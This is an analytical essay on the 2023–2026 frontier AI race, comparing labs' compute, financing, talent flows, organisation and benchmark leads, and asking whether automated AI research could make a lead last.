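The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable, because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from this power by assuming that OpenAI bought the same mix of GPUs as Nvidia's other customers (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025, and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

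Anthropic's figure comes partly from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to misstate its rival's capacity. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly $6.8 billion, only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, which would suggest a much smaller fleet of chips. Epoch AI's possible explanations for the mismatch include the lower price of Anthropic's Amazon and Google chips and capacity that arrived late in the year.

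Google DeepMind's compute is harder still to estimate, because Google owns far more than its lab uses. By the end of 2025 Google had bought chips with the computing power of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. About 3.4 million of these were probably running. Google says that half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, which includes outside customers and companies that use Gemini. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research take 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half, or 46 per cent overall, which gives the 1.58 million in the table. The true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

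Owning compute does not reliably predict which company leads. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Of these five, only Google has had the most capable model at any point since GPT-4 lost the lead. OpenAI and Anthropic have led repeatedly while renting almost all their chips.

The ranking may also have changed during 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly triple its 2025 spending. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), outside forecasters expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to reach five or six gigawatts by the end of the year, so Anthropic would have caught up with OpenAI.

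### Research or customers

A developer's total compute is a poor indicator of how much it can put into its next model. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for serving users. In 2024 a larger share went to research.

Anthropic leans further towards research, as its share prospectus shows. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) sets out the figures for the first half of each year:

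| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Research and internal use rose from about half of Anthropic's compute to two-thirds in a year when its revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic says that throughout the year customers wanted more compute than it had. It could have sold them more, but it gave priority to building better models.

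This narrows OpenAI's advantage. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025. If Anthropic divided its chips in the same proportions as its spending in the two half-years in the table, it had about 610,000 to 790,000 for research at that time. Some of that computing power ran Claude for Anthropic's own staff, so the comparison is rough.

By the third quarter of 2026, developers who paid to use Google's models were using nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Epoch AI thinks it quite plausible that DeepMind had more research compute than OpenAI in 2025, which makes it even harder to blame the failure of Gemini 3.5 Pro on a shortage of chips.

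### Paying with profits, debt and other people's money

Alphabet pays for compute mainly with its own profits, but in 2026 these stopped being enough. In the third quarter its businesses generated $42.3 billion in cash, while it spent $51.4 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Its *free cash flow*, the cash left after this capital expenditure, was negative for the second quarter in a row, at minus $9.1 billion, compared with plus $24.6 billion a year earlier.

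About $5 billion of Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall in free cash flow came from paying a 2018 European Commission fine, so the underlying gap was closer to $4 billion. But spending is still rising. Alphabet expects capital expenditure of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that it must spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to reach that range. Alphabet has said it will spend significantly more in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that analysts expect free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter that ends in September 2027.

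Alphabet covered the gap by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter. In June it had announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). It did not need the money urgently, since IBTimes UK reported that it ended September with $265.1 billion in cash and securities. At the third quarter's rate of cash outflow, that would last about seven years. The spending is also bringing in business. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion while Alphabet's cash flow was negative (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and the division's operating profit more than tripled to $11.1 billion.

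Meta can also draw on its advertising business, which brings in more than $200 billion a year. Early in 2025 it said that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business rather than generative AI. That business also runs on large AI models, so Meta can use many of its chips profitably even if its Muse models fail. SpaceXAI relies on SpaceX's satellite business, on borrowing and on rent from other developers.

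OpenAI and Anthropic depend on customers and investors for money. The table compares each company's spending on compute with its revenue. The figure for OpenAI's 2025 revenue comes from *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that relays press reports of OpenAI's accounts. The 2026 figures are OpenAI's own forecasts.

| Developer and period | Compute | Revenue | Compute per dollar of revenue |
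|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | $13.1 billion | $1.25 |
| OpenAI, 2026, forecast | $50 billion | $35 billion | $1.43 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.6 billion | $1.48 |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $8.95 billion | $16.3 billion | $0.55 |

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more on compute than they earned. Anthropic's revenue then grew to more than cover its compute costs, while OpenAI still needs investors to pay for part of its compute and all its other costs. OpenAI may do better than its forecast. It has told investors that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion after the launch of GPT-6 Astra and should reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

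Anthropic's position weakened a little in the autumn. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing costs rose by $5 billion in the third quarter, which would bring them to about $10.5 billion, or 62 cents per dollar of revenue. With all costs included, the company returned to an operating loss that quarter.

### Why the spending may not last

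In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that world spending on AI chips and data centres would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. The world's stock of AI compute was roughly tripling each year, while OpenAI's was quadrupling. The best argument that this growth cannot continue is that spending is already large relative to the world economy, and OpenAI's compute cannot grow faster than the world's indefinitely.

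If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 per cent of the world's compute and kept growing at OpenAI's rate, while the rest of the world did not speed up, their share would grow by a third each year, reaching 40 per cent after about two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the world's total. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI every year, even allowing for better chips. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

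If spending levelled off, compute would still grow, because data centres would keep adding chips each year and newer chips would be better. But Mertens and colleagues point out that frontier progress would then have to depend more on methods, and they estimate it would slow significantly.

A financial squeeze could come sooner. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) reports that Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031. Anthropic's commitments come to $900.9 billion, more than any of the earlier counts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due within a year of the end of September. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, so it would comfortably cover that amount if sales grew for another year, but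 not if they fell sharply.

Anthropic must pay most of these bills whether or not it uses the chips, while many of its customers pay only for what they use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) presents this mismatch as the main weakness of the business. Anthropic's largest deal for Nvidia chips, with SpaceXAI, has grown to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips arrive. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic can give notice to leave this deal from early 2027. But Anthropic cannot cancel its minimum payments to Google and Amazon unless they break the contracts.

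Anthropic warned investors that the companies building its data centres also depend on loans, and that if lenders withdraw, capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most commercial frontier labs carry more debt relative to income than other industries would tolerate. Their description fits xAI, before SpaceX bought it, better than it fits Anthropic, which still held most of the money it had raised.

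Investors were nervous when Anthropic listed its shares. The Nasdaq, an American stock index dominated by technology companies, had fallen by more than 11 per cent since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They still paid more per share than the range Anthropic had first proposed. Including a private sale to Google, Nvidia and others, Anthropic raised $107.3 billion, enough to pay a year of its commitments even with no revenue.

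OpenAI would probably have to cut spending first if investors lost confidence. Its compute costs more than its customers pay, and it has already had to shrink its latest funding round. Alphabet could keep buying chips for years from its profits and savings, though its shareholders might object. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10 per cent within hours of its October results, on the day Google announced Carbon.

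## People, methods and organisation

Compute does not explain Google DeepMind's low ranking in July 2026, because the company had a large stock of chips. Developers with similar resources could perform differently because some have better people or methods that competitors lack, or because they divide their people and chips differently between projects.

### Noam Shazeer's moves

Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000, where his work included the search engine's spelling checker, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. In 2017 he was one of the eight inventors of the Transformer. He left in 2021, after Google refused to release the chatbot he had built with Daniel De Freitas, and the two founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

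In August 2024 Google rehired both men and hired part of their research team in a $2.7 billion deal. Quartz (2026) reports that the deal gave Google non-exclusive rights to Character.AI's technology. Google did not buy the company, and Character.AI could license the same technology to others, so Google was presumably paying mostly for the people. The price was about four times what Google had probably paid for DeepMind ten years earlier.

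Shazeer became a vice-president of engineering and co-led Gemini with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. In June 2026, less than two years after his return, he left for OpenAI.

His two departures from Google are the closest thing to an experiment on how much one researcher matters, but the result is unclear. Without him, Google trained PaLM but had no model as good as GPT-4. After he returned, Google took first place several times, then fell well behind while he was still one of Gemini's leaders. Four months after he left again, it was back in first place. Five months is probably too short for him to have shaped OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so the effects of his latest move may not show up in either company's models until 2027.

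### Who gains staff and who loses them

Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, published its figures:

| Developer | Hires per departure | Growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 12 in spring 2023, about 2 in summer 2026 | 27% a year |
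| Meta | 3 in 2025 | Not given |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% a year |
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 152% a year |

A lab's ratio of hires to departures depends on its growth as well as its staff's loyalty. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 a year. If one grows by 10 per cent, it hires 200 people and has a ratio of 2. If the other doubles in size, it hires 1,100 and has a ratio of 11, though its staff are no more loyal. Part of Anthropic's advantage over DeepMind therefore comes from growing much faster.

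Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. A 2025 report by the venture capital firm SignalFire found that DeepMind's engineers were almost 11 times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for DeepMind, according to Fortune (2025). But DeepMind had kept 78 per cent of the people it hired over the previous two years, close to Anthropic's 80 per cent. OpenAI had kept only 67 per cent, yet it took first place with GPT-5 two months after the report.

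Zeki also reported a net loss of language-model specialists at DeepMind, because they made up 19.2 per cent of leavers but only 15.6 per cent of joiners. Those shares don't establish a net loss without the total numbers of leavers and joiners. If DeepMind hired two people for each one it lost, it gained about 31 specialists for every 19 who left. It may still have lost its best specialists, which a headcount would not show.

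If departures caused developers to fall behind, they should come first. Mostly they did not:

| Who left | Position when they left | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei's group, from OpenAI, late 2020 | OpenAI had just released GPT-3 | GPT-4 was the best model for a year |
| Shazeer and De Freitas, from Google, 2021 | Google had strong unreleased chatbots | Google had no equal to GPT-4 |
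| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, from xAI, February 2026 | xAI had lost first place six months earlier | Grok 4.5 ranked fourth in July |
| Shazeer, John Jumper, Dean and others, from Google, June to August 2026 | Google was well behind the leaders | Google was first in late October |

Google in 2021 is the only case where people left before the developer fell behind. Google's refusal to release a chatbot helps explain both why they left and why it fell behind.

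In 2026 Google's fall in the rankings probably helped cause the departures. Current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of frustration with Google's place in the race, low morale, large cash offers, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) adds that some researchers expect AI to automate much of their work, so they want to use their skills to earn high pay while they can.

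### The companies that leavers founded

Many researchers leave to start their own labs, and investors have put large sums into these labs. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 new labs that raised $23 billion over two years. Fewer than 35 per cent of them had a commercial product. Radical Ventures, a firm that invests in such labs, counts more than 40 that raised $40 billion over three years. Both sums are less than OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026.

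Three of the best-known labs have little in common beyond famous founders:

| | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab | Discovery Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main founders | Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist | Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, all from Google |
| Founded | June 2024 | Early 2025 | August 2026 |
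| Raised | $7 billion or $8 billion | $2 billion in its first round | Not disclosed |
| Staff | More than 50 | About 200 | Not disclosed |
| Released | No model by August 2026 | Tinker, a service for adapting models, and Inkling, an open-weight model | Nothing yet |

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest case of investors betting on one researcher. It had about 20 employees when investors valued it at $30 billion, and it said it would sell nothing until it had built AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts its total funding at $7 billion, but The Economist gives $8 billion, which matches the sum of the reported rounds of $1 billion, $2 billion and $5 billion. In August 2026 Globes quoted an investor who expected a first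 model within about a week, but Singh, writing in October, doesn't mention one.

Thinking Machines has gone furthest. In July 2026 it released Inkling, which it had trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, the training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Inkling scored 41 on Artificial Analysis's index, the best result for an American open-weight model at the time, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*. The leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot then scored between 57 and 60. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says the model is "not the strongest overall model available today" and recommends it as a base for customers to adapt.

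Discovery Loop wants to automate whole cycles of experiments in machine learning, science and engineering. Its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), lists Alphabet as an investor and long-term supplier of computing, so Google kept a financial interest in the work of the people who left. Jacobs, a partner at Radical Ventures, which co-led the funding, called Discovery Loop's founders "perhaps the most pedigreed AI founding team ever". The press reported valuations of $10 billion and then $50 billion, but investors had confirmed neither by mid-November, according to FutureSearch (2026).

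### Why money has rarely been enough

Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, attribute the departures from Thinking Machines to pay, chips and a lack of products. Shares in a new lab may become very valuable one day, but employees of Google and Meta can sell theirs within months. Thinking Machines lost its co-founder Andrew Tulloch to Meta in late 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz to OpenAI in January 2026. Lilian Weng stepped down in July, citing her health, and rejoined OpenAI within days.

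These departures were also part of the reason Thinking Machines failed to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports*. In September 2026 the company was discussing raising $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. FutureSearch writes that the round has closed, but it cites a headline in which the company is only "closing in" on it.

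Chips are the more basic problem. Anthropic pays SpaceXAI about $15 billion a year for 325,000 GPUs. At that price, the first $2 billion Thinking Machines raised would rent about 43,000 GPUs for a year, leaving nothing for salaries. Anthropic ended 2025 with the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s.

DeepSeek and Moonshot got much closer to the frontier with limited hardware, which suggests that chips alone do not explain a lab's progress. Kahn and Goldman point out that the Chinese labs do not compete for the same researchers as the American ones. This may make it easier for the Chinese labs to keep a team together long enough to build several models in a row.

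It is still early to judge Thinking Machines and SSI. Anthropic, also founded by people who had left a leading lab, needed about three years to produce a model that could compete with GPT-4, and it started when a training run cost far less. Thinking Machines is less than two years old. SSI has chosen not to compete in the usual way, so its lack of a ranked model is not yet evidence of failure.

### How methods spread

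A better method gives a developer an advantage only until others learn it. Google published the Transformer and DeepMind published its Chinchilla results, and competitors used both. DeepMind has since become more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had tightened its internal reviews and begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months. Tom Hurd, who founded Zeki, told Nolan that DeepMind's record in hiring and keeping researchers had worsened over the same period. If the stricter rules drove away researchers who wanted to publish, some of them took their knowledge of DeepMind's methods to competitors.

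Hiring spreads knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how a lab cleans its data. Meta was paying for this knowledge in 2025. California, where most of the American labs are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer can usually change labs at once. Some labs guard against smaller leaks. JNS reports that SSI made job candidates leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks wireless signals, before entering its offices.

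A developer can also work out a method from hints. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its model o1 but disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that more training and more thinking time improved the results. Other labs learned from this that the approach was worth a large investment, and DeepSeek released R1 within months. DeepSeek could also build on its own earlier work, having published its way of comparing groups of answers in February 2024.

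The influence of leaks is harder to assess. In mid-2023 unconfirmed reports described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, and several labs later released models of that type. But Google had published the idea years before, so the reports may only have encouraged work already under way.

Labs can also use one model to help train another. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, to help generate Inkling's early post-training data, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. The company plans to use only its own data for its next model. American labs have accused Moonshot of distilling their models. In this case an American lab used Moonshot's model, which Moonshot had published for anyone to use.

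### What the law forbids

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code for Grok. Judge Rita Lin dismissed one version of the suit in February 2026 and the next on 15 June. She wrote that continuing would be "futile" and made the second dismissal with prejudice, which means xAI cannot file the claim again.

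xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI depended on OpenAI's conduct as well as that of Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer. A judge dismissed it after xAI failed to show that OpenAI had induced Li to misuse xAI's secrets, or that Li had revealed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed secrets.

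A lab may therefore hire a competitor's engineers and use their general skill and experience. It risks liability if it encourages them to bring secrets or knowingly uses the secrets they bring, but the competitor will struggle to prove this without evidence from inside the lab. According to Axios, more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. If Apple can prove this more specific accusation, it will have the kind of evidence that xAI lacked.

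### How the labs organised themselves

Most of the leading developers hire from the same small group of people and read the same papers. They differ more in how they are organised.

| Developer | Labs | Main effort | Who controlled the chips | From announcement to public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 to April 2023 | Two | Products at Google Brain, games and science at DeepMind | Google, which divided them between the labs | LaMDA: 14 months from the paper to Bard |
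| OpenAI, 2020 to 2023 | One | GPT models | OpenAI, within what Microsoft supplied | GPT-4: same day, for subscribers |
| DeepSeek, 2024 to 2025 | One | Efficient language models | DeepSeek | R1: same day |
| Google, summer 2026 | One | Flash models, coding and cloud customers | Google, which also rented TPUs to Anthropic | Gemini 3.5 Pro: never released |
| Anthropic, 2026 | One | Programming and business customers | Anthropic, which rented them from several companies | Mythos: selected partners only in April |

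Organisation is most convincing as an explanation at Google, because so much else there stayed the same. While it ran two separate labs, Google had no model equal to GPT-4. Within two years of merging them, it had a model that led Arena's blind votes. In 2026 it again divided its effort, this time among Flash, coding and cloud customers, and did not release its flagship model.

DeepMind moved most of AlphaFold's original authors to other work, including Gemini, and 13 of the 29 people who wrote the main AlphaFold 2 paper have now left. One former engineer told Nolan that people had joined a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

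The merged lab failed to produce Gemini 3.5 Pro, but it had taken first place in November 2025 and February 2026, and it did so again in October 2026. Its organisation hardly changed between these results, so it cannot easily explain both. Koray Kavukcuoglu's promotion in August came too late to explain the recovery. It is also hard to know in advance which arrangements will work. Having several teams try different approaches to Flash looks like a distraction now, but it would look wise if one of them had found a way to make the Pro model much better.

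Chance also plays a part. A lab can have good people and a sensible structure and still produce a disappointing model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

Having two separate labs therefore explains Google's weakness before 2023 much better than any change of organisation explains its failure to produce a new flagship model in summer 2026. By then, Google DeepMind had the authority that neither lab had before the merger.

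## How long leads last, and whether automated research will change that

Chips, methods and people have moved between labs, and first place has moved with them. The table shows which developer has led since the release of GPT-4, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers the whole period on one scale. Consecutive records by the same developer count as one lead. Scores and release dates up to August 2026 come from Epoch AI, and later scores come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

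| Lead began | Developer | Leading models and scores | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 (126.2) | 352 days |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) | 40 days |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo (127.6), GPT-4o (128.8) | 72 days |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 84 days |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini (136.6), o1 (142.7) | 200 days |
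| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) | 16 days |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 (147.1), o3-pro (147.5), GPT-5 (150.0), GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | 216 days |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | 23 days |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1), GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2), GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 180 days |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (162.5), Claude Fable 5.1 (164) | 86 days |
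| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (166) | About 68 days |
| About 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, then Anthropic or OpenAI | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two | Continuing |

The length of GPT-6 Astra's lead assumes that neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor Gemini 4 Carbon passed it in October.

No model has matched GPT-4's year in first place. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leading model between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. But leads did not keep getting shorter after the initial drop from GPT-4's year. Sixteen models took the lead and lost it between February 2024 and June 2026, and the first eight and the last eight each had a median lead of about 48 days.

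A developer's lead can outlast that of any one of its models. After GPT-4 lost first place, OpenAI still led for about three-quarters of the time, because it kept replacing its own best model before anyone else could. Anthropic led for about a fifth of the time and Google for about 4 per cent.

Most of these changes are too small to be sure of. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven weeks of progress adds up to just under two points, while the likely range for GPT-5.5 Pro's score alone is nearly six points wide. Scores also move even when the model hasn't changed, because Epoch AI recalculates all of them together as new results come in. In Epoch AI's data from around July 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro still led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, but by September Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. On the July figures, much of Anthropic's 86-day lead would disappear.

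### A second index

Artificial Analysis's index gives a different list of leaders. The two agree at some dates and not at others:

| Date | First on the Epoch Capabilities Index | First on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Late July 2025 | OpenAI | xAI |
| Late November 2025 | Google | Google |
| Late February 2026 | OpenAI | Google |
| Mid-July 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic |
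| Early September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |

On the Artificial Analysis index, first place passed between developers at least seven times from July 2025 to November 2026, compared with about five times on Epoch AI's index. Leads therefore look even shorter on the Artificial Analysis index, and OpenAI's dominance mostly disappears. xAI never led Epoch AI's index, though Grok 4 missed first place by only 0.6 points.

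Some of those changes came from revisions to the index, which erased a five-point lead in a week. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it scored 61 against 66 for Claude Fable 5.1. Four days later Artificial Analysis published a new version with different tests, and the scores became 55 and 57. Three days after that, another version put both models on 53, according to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. Artificial Analysis was sensibly raising the share of private tests from 20 to 45 per cent, to make it harder for models to do well by memorising answers.

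Which model leads also depends on the measure. Gemini 4 Argon trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by five points on the Artificial Analysis index in October. But it came first on the Vals index, which weights tasks in finance, coding, law and tax by each sector's share of the US economy, with 68.9 per cent to Opus 5.5's 67.0, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. Results also depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own software and 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

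### The argument for a lasting lead

Past leads gave labs fame and customers, which did not make the next model much easier to build. The next lead might make it easier, if AI does a large part of a lab's research. The lab with the best model would then also have the best automated researchers, so it could build a better model sooner, and that model would speed up the research again. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman believe this process, called recursive self-improvement, will soon run without people.

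Investors are acting on the same idea. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines to lead work on AI self-improvement at OpenAI, and that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it. Discovery Loop, founded by Jeff Dean, plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first.

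The effect of automated research on a lead depends heavily on how much it speeds up each company. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, meaning its rival would need three months at its present speed to match what the leader has today. If AI doubles the speed of the leader's research but doesn't speed up the rival's, the leader does two months of work each month, and its lead grows by a month every month. After a year it is 15 months ahead.

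That assumes the rival never speeds up, which is hard to believe. If any lab instead doubles its speed once it has a model as good as the leader's present one, the leader speeds up now and the rival three months later. By then the leader has done six months' worth of work at the old speed. From then on both labs run at double speed, so the rival needs three months to do the same work. It is still three months behind, although the gap in ability has doubled.

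Research also involves waiting. A researcher with a new idea has to train models to test it, and a faster programmer does not make the chips run faster. Say three-quarters of the time goes on experiments and one-quarter on everything else, and AI doubles the speed of everything else:

time for a month's work = 0.75 + 0.25 / 2 = 0.875 months

The leader's research then runs 1 / 0.875, or about 1.14, times as fast. Even if AI did its quarter of the work instantly, research would run only about 1.33 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit *Amdahl's law*, the principle that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole.

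The lead can shrink if the rival learns from the leader. Suppose the rival can skip a third of its experiments because it already knows which approach worked. A month's work then takes it 0.75 months, with 0.50 for experiments and 0.25 for everything else, so it works 1.33 times as fast without any help from AI. The table gives the lead in months of research at the old speed.

| Time from now | AI doubles the speed of all the leader's research | AI doubles the speed of a quarter of it | The same, and the rival skips a third of its experiments |
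|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 months | 9.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 15.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 |

The last column exaggerates how much a rival gains late in the chase, because a rival that has nearly caught up has less left to copy. The three-quarters figure is also invented, and nobody outside the labs knows the real one. That figure would matter less to a lab that could learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, and automated researchers might be good at finding ways to do that.

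A lab with more chips can run more experiments at once, so full automation may favour the developer with the most compute over the one that automates first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly predicts that once AI systems can build their successors, the pace of progress would depend on compute and on how efficiently they use it. According to i-SCOOP's summary of a DeepMind paper, progress could keep accelerating, or it could level off when experiments, chip-making or money fail to keep up.

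### What developers report about their own research

Google DeepMind has published the most sceptical account. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October, the company found no significant speed-up of its AI research as a whole. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), sets out the evidence:

- AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the lab's production code.
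- The share of code changes that staff handed over completely to an agent rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September. The other 88 per cent or so still needed a person to steer or contribute.
- Argon could do only about half the tasks in an internal test of research work.
- DeepMind's own index of Gemini's ability, built from 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April and by 0.091 before. That is 30 per cent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

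Argon was above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and investment in the organisation. The assessment also drew on a survey of only 12 senior managers and specialists, so its evidence is weaker than the figures suggest. The speed-up could be real even though it was "not significant". A 30 per cent gain would matter a great deal, and a few months of data could easily fail to confirm it.

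Six weeks later the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and their faster release (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He did not say that the process ran by itself. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he also credited Google's own chips and data centres, and decisions DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier.

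The October report dealt with Argon, while Kavukcuoglu was also talking about Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. AI can also be a major factor in releasing four models in five weeks without making the underlying research much faster. Kavukcuoglu had a reason to be enthusiastic, since Alphabet had recently lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day over its spending on AI. The October report deserves more weight than the interview, at least for the period it covers, because it supports its claims with numbers.

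An earlier Google result shows how a large gain in one step can become a small gain overall. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, sped up a calculation used to train Gemini by 23 per cent. Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that this cut total training time by about 1 per cent, which implies that the calculation had taken up only about a twentieth of the run.

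Anthropic reports much bigger gains. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because it measures lines of code and not their value. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

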